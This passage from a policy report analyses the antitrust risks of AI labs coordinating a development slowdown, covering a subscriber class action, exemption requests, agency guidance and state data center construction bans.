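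Whether labs adopt limits individually, as in Kaplan's account of Pachocki's idea, or together may therefore matter a great deal. If each lab sets its own limit after reading the others' blog posts, they may avoid an agreement but still be sued. In September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the companies reached an illegal deal largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three endorsed it. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

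Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July statement, which the article attributes to the labs. If this is the letter that IFP describes, employees signed it, which makes it weaker evidence of an agreement between companies. Publicly supporting a slowdown is also not a promise to slow down. But the threat of a long case is enough to make other companies cautious.

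Damages could be small compared with spending on the buildout. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for a year. Damages would be $240 million, tripled under antitrust law to $720 million, which is less than one month's rent for Colossus 1. A larger class, claims from business customers or suits by state attorneys general could raise the total considerably. A court could also order the companies to end the arrangement, which would matter more than the damages to anyone relying on it.

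### Guidance, exemptions and the government as host

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. By October, AI companies had apparently gone further and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A waiver for conversations would let companies discuss how to pace development, but it would not protect an agreement to do so.

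The companies don't all agree that they need an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and saw no need for a waiver to talk. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, said companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption deserve deep suspicion, because both can protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Gomez has a commercial reason to object, as the leading companies do to want protection, but a cap based on current capacity would favor whoever had already built the most.

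Felstead suggests that Congress amend an existing law on joint research to cover output restrictions that are tied to specific dangers, limited in time and subject to review. The law limits plaintiffs to their actual losses and guarantees a rule-of-reason analysis, but it currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could also copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at defined thresholds, because a company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with anyone and its rivals are subject to the same limit. Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.

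Agency guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into new ones. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. But guidance only describes how the agencies intend to use their powers, so subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue, although courts may find the guidance persuasive.

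The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports how a group of antitrust experts answered this question in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety at all, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* case. The Chamber, a business lobby, published selected anonymous answers without a vote count, so they don't show how widely experts hold these views.

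The White House accord shows how the government could host meetings among the companies. Regular meetings to set safety standards look much less like a cartel when officials know about them and the agenda stays narrow. But a president's invitation does not exempt the companies from competition law. If they used those meetings to agree on a date before which nobody would train, or on a cap on gigawatts, they would face the same legal questions as before.

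### Building bans

A state or city can limit construction without asking rivals to agree. The pause that New Mexico's next governor plans and the halt to new connections in Texas both work this way, and the November 2026 elections may lead to more limits. These limits are commitments to restraint imposed from outside, and a developer that breaks one can lose its permit or its electricity supply.

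Such a ban applies to every developer in one place but affects them unequally. A pause in New Mexico could block OpenAI's capacity at Project Jupiter but wouldn't affect SpaceX's sites in Memphis. Developers with operating sites in the state would keep them, and their powered buildings would become more valuable. If the ban exempted projects under construction, it would also give other developers a reason to break ground before it took effect.

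Much of the construction would probably move to other states. Suppose a state with 20% of planned US capacity bans new sites, and three-quarters of the projects reappear elsewhere a year later. The country loses 5% for good, and another 15% arrives a year late. The loss would be larger if many states acted together, or if the projects had to return to the back of a five-year queue for power. Developers with flexible contracts could move most easily. Oracle can't end its lease at Jupiter, so a ban there might leave it paying for buildings without electricity.

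IFP's main objection is that a ban on data centers also blocks capacity for uses unrelated to dangerous research, including safety work. This is not a drawback for the many supporters of local bans who have other aims, such as lower electricity bills or less demand for water. But a ban in one state is a weak way to control the pace of frontier AI development, and even a national ban would leave developers free to rent capacity abroad, at sites like the one in Nusajaya, Malaysia.
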